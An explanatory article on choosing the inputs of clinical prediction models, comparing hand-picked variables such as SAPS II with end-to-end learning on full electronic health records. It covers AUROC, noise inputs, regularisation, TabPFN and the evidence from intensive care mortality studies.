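# Choosing the inputs of clinical machine learning models: feature selection versus end-to-end learning

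## What does it mean to curate the inputs of a clinical model?

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient and returns the probability of a medical event, such as death during a hospital stay or a new diagnosis within the year. Each piece of information that the model may use is an input. An input can be a patient's age, a blood test result, or just the fact that a doctor ordered the test. Statisticians usually call an input a "variable", and machine learning researchers usually call it a "feature".

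To curate a clinical model's inputs is to decide which inputs it receives and in what form. This includes feature selection, which is choosing a subset of the available inputs by expert judgement or with an algorithm. It also includes feature engineering, which is building new inputs by hand from raw data, for example by reducing a day of blood pressure readings to the lowest one. In end-to-end learning, developers skip most of this work and train the model on raw or nearly raw data, from which it learns its own features.

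Researchers disagree about whether end-to-end learning makes curation unnecessary. Predicting death in intensive care is a useful task for comparing the two approaches, because clinicians have used hand-picked variables for it since 1981 and researchers now also use neural networks.

### What a health record holds

The inputs of clinical models today come from the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital stores what its staff measure, order and write down. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public, de-identified example from one Boston hospital. The dataset covers 73,181 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019, and the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of them.

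Bedside staff chart vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, along with infusions and urine output. The laboratory adds test results. An ordering system logs each request for a drug, a scan or a consultation. Nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so the record holds both the prescription and the doses given. Trained coders later read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes for billing. The record also contains discharge summaries and radiology reports as free text.

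Most entries carry a timestamp, and bedside events carry two, one for when the measurement applied and one for when staff validated it. The gap matters for establishing what information existed at a given hour. The volume is also large. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive care records from the health system Mass General Brigham that contain 959 million events, or roughly 5,200 per hospital encounter.

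### Seventeen variables, or every event

*A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) presents a typical curated model. Its developers collected data on 13,152 patients in 137 intensive care units across 12 countries and chose only 17 variables: 12 physiological measurements, age, the type of admission and three serious underlying diseases.

People also decided what form those 17 inputs take. The score uses the worst value from the past 24 hours and converts it to points, using the scoring table in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version*. A heart rate between 70 and 119 scores 0 points, one of 160 or more scores 7, and one below 40 scores 11. A systolic blood pressure under 70 adds 13. An 82-year-old (18 points) whose heart rate reached 165 and whose systolic pressure fell to 65 therefore has 38 points from these three variables alone. A formula converts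 the total into a probability of death. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it discards a lot of information. A patient whose pressure dipped once for five minutes gets the same 13 points as one whose pressure stayed down all day.

Lyu and colleagues instead built TWICE, a neural network that receives the stay as a sequence of tokens. Each token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 4,986 entries. The sequence starts with the patient's sex, race, ethnicity, age band and year of admission, then lists known diagnoses from before the admission. The events of the stay follow in time order. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the name of the test and one for which tenth of the usual distribution the value falls in. Other tokens mark the passage of time, such as "5 to 15 minutes".

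The network has 79 million adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so that the network predicts each next token from the ones before it, with no instruction about which measurements matter for survival. To get a risk of death, the researchers stop the record 24 hours after admission to intensive care, feed in the latest 2,048 tokens and have the network generate 50 possible continuations. If the patient dies in 10 of the 50, the predicted risk is 20%. (They leave out any continuation that hits a length limit before its outcome is clear.)

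### Training, testing and AUROC

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit the data on past patients. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising those patients, so developers hold back some patients as a test set and measure performance on them. Lyu and colleagues trained on 90% of patients, used 5% as a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and tested once on the remaining 5%.

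They divided the data by patient rather than by hospital stay. Records from one person resemble each other, so if some are used for training and others for testing, a model can score well by recognising the person instead of the disease (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*).

The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pair every patient who died with every patient who survived, and count the pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died:

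$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If 10 of 100 patients die, there are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A model that gives the patient who died the higher risk in 774 of those pairs has an AUROC of 0.86. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SAPS II reached 0.88 on the patients its developers used to build it and 0.86 on the 35% they had held back, so it had overfitted very little.

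AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but make all the probabilities wrong. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed ones, and models with similar AUROCs can differ in calibration. Across 19 intensive care predictions, TWICE had almost the same average AUROC as the best conventional model that Lyu and colleagues built (0.836 against 0.834), but its calibration error was more than twice as large.

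A test set from the same hospital is also limited because its patients went through the same wards, machines and habits of care as the training patients. External validation, or testing on patients from somewhere else, is harder. Over the 17 predictions that the researchers could score in both places, TWICE averaged 0.830 on its home test set and 0.737 on MIMIC-IV, without retraining.

### Two choices that the debate merges

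SAPS II and TWICE differ in how many inputs the developers admit, a chosen few or everything in the record, and in whether people or the model build the features. These choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations. The least familiar is a network like TWICE that receives only event types chosen by clinicians, which Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) present in *Representation Before Training*.

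| | People build the features | The model builds the features |
|---|---|---|
| **Some inputs** | SAPS II: 17 variables turned into points | Transformer on clinician-chosen event types, 397 vocabulary entries (Lee and colleagues) |
| **All inputs** | Boosted trees on summaries of every event in the past 24 hours (Lyu and colleagues) | TWICE: transformer on the event stream as tokens |

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current chatbots. Boosted trees are an older method that doesn't use deep learning. The algorithm builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

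A study that compares a short bedside score with a neural network on the full record is comparing opposite corners of this table. If the network wins, we can't tell whether the extra inputs or the learned features helped. People tend to forget the lower left cell, but the boosted trees there are a strong competitor. They are the conventional model that tied with TWICE on average, and they beat it by 0.024 AUROC at predicting death in intensive care.

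Lee and colleagues mainly changed the first choice. They trained the same kinds of transformer on the same hospital stays, once on the native MIMIC-IV stream with its 17,752 vocabulary entries and once on the 397 entries of a shared format that dozens of clinician-scientists had designed. The models trained on the shared format did better on four of eight groups of outcomes and worse on two. For example, they predicted abnormal vital signs more accurately and the start of dialysis less accurately. The shared format also merges codes and standardises units, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of feature selection from that of feature engineering.

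"All inputs" is a loose description, because token models still curate their inputs during data preparation, where the curation is less visible. Lyu and colleagues merged codes that appear in fewer than 0.5% of patients and arranged events from the same minute in a fixed clinical order. They also added hand-built tokens for the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes, with cut-offs from a standard definition of lung failure. TWICE also receives a token when someone writes a note, but none of the note's text.

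### From severity scores to Deep Patient

Early clinical models used hand-picked inputs. Knaus and colleagues developed the original APACHE scale for intensive care in 1981, according to *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, and the second version, in 1985, cut its variables from 34 to 12. SAPS II followed the same pattern, as did scores in other fields, such as CHADS2 for stroke and MELD for liver transplants.

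Electronic records then gave researchers thousands of possible inputs, but for years they kept using a few dozen. A systematic review of 107 prediction studies on such records, published between 2009 and 2014, found that the studies used a median of 27 variables. Only 37 of the studies used repeated measurements over time.

Weng and Szolovits (2019), in *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*, describe the benefits and drawbacks of having experts choose a model's variables. Clinicians can interpret the resulting model, but the selection is hard to repeat for every new disease and hospital, and it may miss patterns that no expert thought to look for.

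*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to have a neural network learn features from patient records. The researchers took the records of about 700,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, counted how often each diagnosis, drug, procedure and test appeared, and added a summary of topics from the clinical notes. This gave 41,072 inputs per patient. They then blanked out some of the inputs at random and trained a three-layer network to reconstruct them from the rest, which requires no outcome labels. The network's final layer describes each patient with 500 numbers, which are the learned features.

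To test them, the researchers trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, to predict which of 78 diseases a patient would develop over the next year. Across 76,214 test patients, forests trained on the 500 learned features averaged an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.659 for forests trained on the raw counts and 0.696 for the best of the simpler compression methods. Because the underlying inputs were identical, this experiment isolates the second choice in the table, and the learned features clearly performed better. The margin depends on the baseline, though. The forests trained on raw counts had 100 trees and used no manually designed features, which made them a much weaker baseline than the boosted trees that tied with TWICE ten years later. In 2018 a team at Google took the idea further by training networks on the entire record, including notes.

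### Five kinds of input a developer might exclude

Miotto and colleagues also excluded any item that appeared in more than 80% of patients or in fewer than five. Developers leave inputs out for different reasons, and these reasons divide the candidate inputs into five kinds.

A noise input has no relation to the outcome in any setting. For example, the patient identifier in MIMIC-IV is noise because the database's creators assigned it at random.

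Leaked inputs contain the outcome or do not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. Billing diagnoses are the standard example. Coders assign them from signed notes, so a code for cardiac arrest may describe the event that a model is supposed to predict on day one. Lyu and colleagues kept diagnosis codes but dated them to discharge, so they cannot inform an earlier prediction.

Some inputs, called care-process signals, record what clinicians did or suspected instead of the patient's physiology. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a hospital stay gains one token when a clinician orders a laboratory test and another when the result arrives. The first token shows only that someone thought the test worth doing. Deep Patient went further, counting tests and ignoring their results. Miotto and colleagues suspected that this hurt the model's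 performance on hypertension and uncomplicated diabetes, because the relevant tests are part of routine checkups and their frequency does little to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

A shortcut predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. Aziz and colleagues give the example of scanner signatures, the traces that a particular machine leaves in its images. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, a network can predict death from that machine's traces, and the prediction fails at a hospital with different equipment.

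The last kind is the sensitive attribute, such as race. TWICE takes race as an input and SAPS II does not. Race may well improve a model's ranking of patients, so the argument for removing it is usually about fairness and what the category represents.

People have used the word "irrelevant" for all five, with a different meaning each time. Miotto and colleagues proposed a statistical compression step to remove "irrelevant factors", by which they meant variation of no use to the model. Johnson and colleagues deleted the social history section from discharge summaries because, they said, it raised the risk of identifying patients and was typically "irrelevant for medical care". Doctors usually use that section to record smoking, drinking and living conditions, any of which could help to predict death.

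A noise input can only lower a model's accuracy or leave it unchanged. Leaked inputs, care-process signals and shortcuts tend to raise the AUROC on a test set from the same hospital, because the patterns that made them predictive in training are present there too. A developer who removes inputs only when doing so improves the test score will therefore usually keep these three kinds.

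## Do irrelevant inputs make a model less accurate?

Irrelevant inputs usually make a model less accurate, by an amount that depends on the number of patients in the training data and on how the model learns. In a plain regression on 1,000 patients, 500 irrelevant inputs can double the error. In a neural network trained on several thousand stays in a children's intensive care unit, nearly 1,200 irrelevant inputs lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

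### What a useless input costs

Suppose a developer adds a column of random numbers to a table of 1,000 patients. The column has no correlation with the outcome across all possible patients, but among these 1,000 it has a small one by chance, typically about 0.03 (one divided by the square root of 1,000) in either direction. Ordinary least squares regression chooses the coefficients that best fit the training patients, so it gives the column a small coefficient. For new patients, that coefficient only adds random error to the predictions.

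Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact cost for a simple case. The inputs follow independent normal distributions, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus random variation with variance σ². If the model includes every input that matters, its expected squared error on a new patient is

$$\text{expected test error} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

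where *n* is the number of training patients and *p* is the number of inputs. No model can get below σ². The fraction is the cost of estimating *p* coefficients from limited data, and it is the same whether an input is useful or not.

With 1,000 patients and 20 inputs, the fraction is 20/979 and the multiplier is 1.02. If the developer adds 500 noise inputs, the fraction becomes 520/479 and the multiplier 2.09. The error has about doubled, even though the model still has its 20 real inputs, because there are now 26 times as many coefficients and the estimate of each one is less precise. With 10,000 patients, the multiplier for 520 inputs is only 1.05.

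Under the same theorem, leaving out a useful input adds its effect to the unexplained variation. Rearranging the formula shows that an extra input lowers the expected error only if it explains more than 1/(n − p − 1) of the variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. For a model that already has 20 inputs, that threshold is about 0.1% with 1,000 patients and 1.3% with 100. A weak but real risk factor can therefore be worth including in a large study but not in a small one.

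As the number of inputs approaches the number of patients, the expected error grows without limit. Past that point it falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin and colleagues show that if the real signal is strong and spread thinly over many inputs, a model that uses all of them can be more accurate than any model that uses a random selection smaller than the number of patients. This is a serious argument for using every input, but it assumes that each extra input carries some signal and that nobody knows which ones carry the most. When the researchers instead added inputs in order of true importance, the best model had fewer inputs than patients. If the extra inputs are pure noise, adding more and more of them eventually makes the model no better than predicting the average for everyone.

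### Lasso, dropout and learned gates

Few developers now use least squares without regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

The lasso is the classic version for regression. It finds the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes. When the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and any coefficient smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. In the example with 1,000 patients (and σ equal to 1), accidental coefficients are typically about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 would let through fewer than one in 500 noise inputs on average. However, real coefficients also shrink by 0.1, and real effects smaller than that disappear.

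Dropout has a similar effect in neural networks. At each training step, the algorithm switches off randomly chosen units, often 20% of them. This often disrupts accidental patterns that depend on one particular combination of units, so training favours patterns that many units support. Dropout makes the network less dependent on any one input without removing any inputs.

A learned gate removes inputs and is trained along with the rest of the network. *DeepSelective* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for intensive care records. The gate has one adjustable weight per input and converts these weights into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps the smallest set of inputs whose probabilities add up to at least 0.5 and multiplies the others by zero. Some randomness during training lets the network try different selections, and a technique called Gumbel-softmax makes the choice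 smooth enough to train by the usual methods. An autoencoder then compresses the remaining inputs into a short summary.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston intensive care records. It predicted death with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.870 for the best of five other neural networks. When they removed the autoencoder but kept the gate, the AUROC fell to 0.852, lower than that of three of the five other networks. The gate alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. They didn't add noise inputs, so their results don't show how well a gate protects against them.

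### The Los Angeles experiment

Laksana, Aczon and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *The Impact of Extraneous Variables on the Performance of Recurrent Neural Network Models*. They used 9,854 stays by 7,356 patients in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles between 2009 and 2017. They represented each stay as a grid with one row for each of 392 real variables, such as heart rate, glucose level or a dose of epinephrine, and one column for each time staff recorded something.

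The researchers then added 1,191 artificial variables, which made up 75% of the resulting input. They created 1,176 of these by drawing three sets of random values from each real variable's overall distribution. They drew the other 15 from five standard distributions, including the normal and the exponential. They also removed some of the values to imitate missing data.

The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. Laksana and colleagues trained it with dropout and a regularisation penalty on 60% of the stays, tuned it on 20% and tested it on 20%, keeping all of a patient's stays in the same group. They compared three sets of inputs (real, real plus artificial, and artificial only) on three outcomes: death in the unit, readmission within 72 hours, and the number of days out of 30 that the child spent outside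 intensive care. They trained each model three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

For death in the unit, the average AUROCs were:

| Hours after admission | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real variables | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Real and artificial variables | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Artificial variables only | 0.463 | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.627 | 0.585 |
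| Number of measurements so far | 0.656 | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.809 |

(The article's prose attributes roughly the second row's figures to the model with real variables only, but the losses that the researchers report match the table.)

The artificial variables lowered the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.008, except for readmission, where it stayed at 0.644. The average error in predicting days outside intensive care rose by 1.6 to 4%, or at most 0.13 days on an error of about three and a half days.

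These differences are small, and the test set is too small to measure them precisely. It contained 1,962 stays with a death rate of 4.33%, or about 85 deaths. With that many deaths, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.94 is roughly ±0.035 by a standard approximation, five times the drop at 24 hours. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because a child who is hard to predict is usually hard for both. Still, the experiment can't distinguish a loss of 0.007 from no loss. The readmission result is based on even fewer events, about 42. The data do make a large loss unlikely.

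### How random numbers predicted death

The most informative result is in the third row of the table, where a model that received only random values reached an AUROC of about 0.65 at six and nine hours instead of the expected 0.5.

The researchers' likely explanation is the timing of the measurements. They drew the random values independently of the patient but placed them at the times when staff had charted something, so a child with 200 recordings still had a sequence of 200 steps. Nurses chart more often when they are worried about a patient, so the length of the sequence helps predict risk even when its values are random. The number of measurements so far, used alone as a predictor, gave an AUROC of 0.66 at three hours and 0.81 at 24 hours.

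The explanation is probably incomplete, because the count becomes more predictive with time, whereas the network's performance on random values peaks at nine hours and then declines. But the same effect seems to appear in the forecasts of days outside intensive care. Over the first 12 hours, the model given only random values had an error of about 4.4 days, compared with 5.1 days for predicting the average for every child.

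The artificial variables therefore carried some information, because the timing of their random values reflected when staff charted. Relying on that timing can become a safety problem if a hospital changes how often its staff chart. The timing hardly affects the main comparison, because the real variables already carried it, but it shows how easily information about clinicians' behaviour gets into a dataset, even one that researchers deliberately filled with random numbers.

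### What the experiment says about feature selection

Laksana and colleagues concluded that developers could train such networks without "spending additional meticulous efforts on feature selection". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that developers training this type of network on a few thousand stays don't need to spend much effort removing noise.

Random noise is the easiest kind of irrelevant input to filter out. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) compared about ten automatic selection methods on 12 datasets to which they had added useless or redundant inputs. The methods largely agreed on what to discard when the added inputs were random. They disagreed more, and some helped little, when the added inputs were corrupted copies of real inputs or products of pairs of real inputs. One of the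 simplest methods, which tests each input separately for a relationship with the outcome, worked well against random inputs but barely improved on no selection when 75% of the inputs were corrupted copies. Cherepanova and colleagues also point out that real datasets rarely contain purely random inputs.

More importantly, the inputs that can harm patients, such as leaked billing codes and scanner traces, are strongly related to the outcome in the training data, unlike noise. The lasso sets weak coefficients to zero and leaves strong ones in place. Dropout and learned gates also favour whatever predicts well in training. Regularisation therefore does not protect against leaked inputs or shortcuts, and tends to keep them.

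For example, Zhang and colleagues list seven inputs that DeepSelective selected for predicting death. Most are direct observations, such as breathing rate and level of consciousness. One is labelled as a "mask" for glucose. The researchers describe it as critical for assessing a patient's metabolic state, but in the standard preparation of this dataset, a mask records whether staff measured something, not what the result was.

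The Los Angeles experiment also could not have detected a misleading input among the 392 real variables, because both main models received all of them and the researchers tested both on patients from the same unit.

### Why plain networks suffer more than trees

The Los Angeles result is also limited to one kind of model at one hospital, as the researchers acknowledge. Clinical data often come as a table, with one row per patient and one column per input. For such tables, the choice of model matters a great deal.

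Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets from many fields, with up to 10,000 training rows in the main experiments. Tree-based models such as random forests and boosted trees performed better, however long the researchers tuned the networks. To find out why, they added random inputs, which widened the gap between trees and plain neural networks, and removed the least informative inputs, which narrowed it. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even when the researchers deleted half of the inputs, starting with the least important.

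Grinsztajn and colleagues explain this by how plain networks combine their inputs. Suppose a developer replaces the columns for age and weight with two blends from which the originals can be recovered. A plain network learns equally well from the blends, since its first layer blends its inputs anyway. A decision tree splits patients on one column at a time, so it learns less easily from them. The researchers confirmed this by randomly blending all the columns in their datasets, after which the networks outperformed the trees.

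Plain neural networks are at a disadvantage when many inputs are irrelevant. A decision tree can ignore an irrelevant input by never splitting on it. A plain network has no built-in preference for the original inputs over combinations of them, so it needs training data to learn which combinations to ignore. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that for any learning method without such a preference, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

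Cherepanova and colleagues trained plain networks on data in which 75% of the inputs were random, the same share as in Los Angeles, with and without first using a random forest to pick out the useful inputs. Selection raised accuracy only from 0.955 to 0.968 on a dataset for predicting types of forest, but from 0.417 to 0.610 on one for recognising gestures. The effect in Los Angeles is thus at the small end of a wide range.

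The same researchers found that a transformer built for tables was about as robust to noise as boosted trees. It represents each column separately before combining them. Still, when half of the inputs were random, selecting inputs with a random forest improved the transformer's score on all 12 datasets, though usually by less than 0.02. The test also favored the selection methods, because the researchers kept exactly as many inputs as there were original ones, a number that developers working with real records don't know.

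### What newer tabular models have changed

Since 2025, the strongest evidence that a neural network can ignore noise in tables has come from TabPFN, a transformer trained on around 100 million artificial tables (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*). A developer gives the model a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patients, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes in a single pass without further training.

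Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN on artificial tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects. Some tables contained useless columns because part of the network had no connection to the outcome, so the model was trained to disregard such columns before it saw any real data. When the researchers added shuffled columns to real datasets, TabPFN lost no more accuracy than tree models did, while a plain neural network lost much more.

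In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) took this further with artificial data. They gave TabPFN 1,500 rows with two informative inputs and added random inputs to raise the total from 4 to 512. The AUROC stayed high and stable throughout. By the formula above, unregularised linear regression with 1,500 rows and 512 inputs would have a multiplier of 1.52. Hu and Ghelichi also examined TabPFN's attention, the weights that determine how much each column contributes to its internal calculations. By the last layer, most of the attention was on the two informative inputs.

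*TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that deep learning had caught up with boosted trees on tabular data when researchers allowed enough time for tuning and combined several versions of each model. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on small datasets.

Results on clinical data are more mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 of TabPFN with 12 conventional models on 12 medical tasks, using between 15 and 1,877 inputs. The best conventional model, usually boosted trees, beat TabPFN on 10 of the 12 tasks, mostly by less than 0.02 AUROC. This comparison favours the conventional models, because the researchers picked the best of the 12 for each task after seeing the scores. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested the newer TabPFN-3.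 Boosted trees beat it on MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and on eICU, another intensive care database (0.792 against 0.759). TabPFN-3 did slightly better on small datasets for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer.

Newer models may also need hand-built features less. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) tests a pipeline that constructs extra features automatically. Compared with only filtering the inputs, the pipeline raised the score of the first TabPFN from 0.843 to 0.877 but lowered that of version 3 from 0.906 to 0.887. The drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit for version 3.

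Users of tabular foundation models such as TabPFN still have to choose inputs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists soft limits of 50,000 rows and 2,000 inputs for TabPFN 2.5, and of a million rows but only 200 inputs for TabPFN-3. A hospital may use many thousands of codes, so someone has to cut them down or summarise them. Hollmann and colleagues advise users that removing or combining inputs using domain knowledge can improve TabPFN's performance.

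### When there are few patients

Many clinical studies are far smaller than the Los Angeles one. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* is a systematic review of models for women who had diabetes during pregnancy. The studies it covers included 75 to 3,203 women, of whom 10 to 608 later developed type 2 diabetes. They had 5 to more than 1,100 candidate inputs. Only one had an appropriately determined sample size.

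One study had 148 women, 21 cases of diabetes, and more than 300 blood lipids as candidate inputs. With 148 patients, the typical chance correlation is about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 patients. If all 300 lipids were useless and independent of one another, the strongest would show a correlation of around 0.25 with the outcome by chance. A lasso threshold of 0.1, which removed nearly all the noise with 1,000 patients, would let through more than 60 of them. A threshold high enough to remove them all would also remove most real effects, which are seldom that strong.

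Flexible models make the problem worse. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) compared neural networks, random forests and support vector machines with logistic regression and single decision trees, using datasets of different sizes simulated from three groups of patients with head injuries or with head and neck cancer. They concluded that the modern techniques, including random forests, need more data. The robustness of trees on tables of 10,000 rows therefore does not guarantee that they will be robust in a study with 21 events.

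Pretrained models such as TabPFN partly avoid this problem because they learn how to treat useless columns from artificial tables rather than from the study's own patients. Their small advantage on the diabetes and heart disease datasets is consistent with this, although those datasets don't have hundreds of candidate inputs for a handful of cases.

Expert knowledge works similarly because it also comes from outside the dataset. An algorithm has to use some of the information in the 21 cases to learn that a lipid is useless, whereas a researcher can exclude the lipid without using any of that information if earlier, larger studies found no link with diabetes.

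## Is a model given the whole record more accurate than one given chosen variables?

A model given the whole record is usually more accurate than one given only the variables of a short clinical score. In the best-known studies, its AUROC is 0.07 to 0.20 higher. Most of that gain seems to come from the extra inputs rather than from deep learning. Logistic regression and boosted trees given a simple summary of the same record are usually almost as accurate as the neural network, and sometimes more accurate.

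### Google's case for the whole record

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for end-to-end learning in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. The researchers, most of them at Google, wrote that every new prediction needs its own dataset of specific variables that someone has to extract and clean. By a common estimate, this preparation takes 80% of the work, so developers use very few variables. The researchers argued that this makes predictions imprecise, so staff get too many false alarms and miss some patients who are in danger. They proposed that a neural network could instead take in the whole record and learn which inputs matter and in what combinations.

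The researchers tested this on 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 adults at two health systems, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and University of Chicago Medicine. The records covered earlier visits as well as the current stay, and the Chicago records also contained free-text notes. The researchers stored every event in one standard format but kept each hospital's own codes. They then split each event into tokens. A drug order could yield tokens for its trade name, generic name and ingredients, and a note yielded one token per word. The average patient had 137,882 tokens at admission and 216,744 at discharge.

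Three different neural networks read these tokens in time order, and the researchers averaged their predictions. They trained separate models for each hospital, each outcome and each time of prediction. For comparison, they built regression models on hand-picked variables, modelled on published clinical scores. The AUROCs on held-out patients were:

| Prediction | UCSF, whole record | UCSF, chosen variables | Chicago, whole record | Chicago, chosen variables |
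|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stay of at least 7 days, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

In the UCSF test set, 170 of 9,624 patients died. To catch 80% of those deaths, or 136, staff using the score would have to check about 1,940 patients, or 14.3 for each death caught. With the deep learning model, they would check about 1,010, or 7.4 per death caught. The model also reached the score's accuracy 24 to 48 hours earlier in the stay.

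In one of the researchers' examples, a woman with metastatic breast cancer died ten days after admission. A day after admission, the network estimated her risk of death at 19.9% and the score estimated it at 9.3%. The score relied mainly on her pulse and three blood tests. The network used her antibiotics, a nurse's rating of her risk of pressure sores, and phrases in her notes about infected fluid around the lung. It also used the word "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube, which someone designing a score by hand would probably not have thought to include.

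Rajkomar and colleagues considered their method new because it reached its accuracy without an expert choosing the variables and used the same data format for every prediction. They did not regard the accuracy itself as their main contribution.

The paper acknowledges that the study was retrospective and did not measure how much each type of data contributed. It can't show whether notes helped, because the two hospitals had different patients and only one hospital's data included notes. The preprint, *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (January 2018), reports that automatically tuning the networks took more than 201,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 23 years on a single processor.

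### How much of the gain came from deep learning?

The main comparison changes both the inputs and the method. The score for predicting death was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its 28 main inputs were the latest blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and 24 common laboratory values. A few of these were substitutes for better inputs. The score lacked urine output and mental status, both of which SAPS II uses, because the two hospitals coded them inconsistently. The network had tens of thousands of inputs.

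The article's supplement contains a fairer test. Tangchitnob (2023), in *Journal Club*, describes two further logistic regressions that the researchers trained on all available inputs. One ignored the order of events, and the other sorted events into five periods by how long ago they happened, from less than a day to more than a year. Neither needed an expert to pick variables, and the researchers set only the time periods by hand.

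Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, report that the regression on simple counts came very close to the three-network ensemble, or within its margin of error, for all three outcomes in the table above. For death in hospital, that margin was about 0.01 in either direction. The ensemble led the 28-variable score by 0.10 at UCSF and 0.07 in Chicago, so nearly all of that lead must have come from the extra inputs, and perhaps 0.01 or 0.02 from deep learning.

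Few readers would have learned this from the main article, which compares the networks only with the scores. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024) point out in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* that the comparison is on the fourth-last page of the supplement. Google's announcement, *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2018), gives an AUROC of 0.86 for long stays against 0.76 for "traditional logistic regression". That regression used chosen variables, such as age, hospital service and laboratory values. Someone who read only the announcement would attribute the 0.10 difference to deep learning, when it comes mostly from the difference in inputs.

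The supplement still supports half of the researchers' argument. Predictions from the whole record, with no expert selection of variables, were more accurate than predictions from 28 variables, and using one data format for every prediction saves the same preparation work whichever method is used. But their results give little reason to think the network's learned features were necessary.

### 13,233 variables and a priest's visit

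In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2019) kept every charted observation, laboratory result and fluid measurement in the MIMIC-III database, including obvious errors. This gave 13,233 variables and 208.6 million events, compared with 31.9 million events in the benchmark that most researchers used for this database.

The researchers turned each event into a token. A text entry such as "Eye Opening 4 Spontaneously" became a token unchanged. They divided the values of each numeric variable into 20 equally common ranges and used one token per range, so a heart rate of 84 became "heart rate, range 8". Each hour, a recurrent network read a weighted average of that hour's tokens and updated its estimate of the patient's risk of death. Using ranges also deals with errors without manual cleaning. The database has tens of thousands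 of physically impossible blood pH readings, which fall together in the outermost range, and the network can learn to ignore that range.

After 48 hours the network's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for SAPS II and 0.66 for OASIS, another intensive care score. Those scores use only the first 24 hours, but the network's extra data can't explain the whole gap, because its AUROC was already 0.80 after 12 hours.

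The scores were weak baselines. SAPS II did worse in this comparison than in its developers' own test, where it reached 0.86. Patient selection may explain part of the drop, because the comparison included only stays with enough data in the first 48 hours. This left out people who died soon after arrival, whose deaths are often the easiest to predict. Deasy and colleagues did not compare their network with a regression or boosted trees on the same events.

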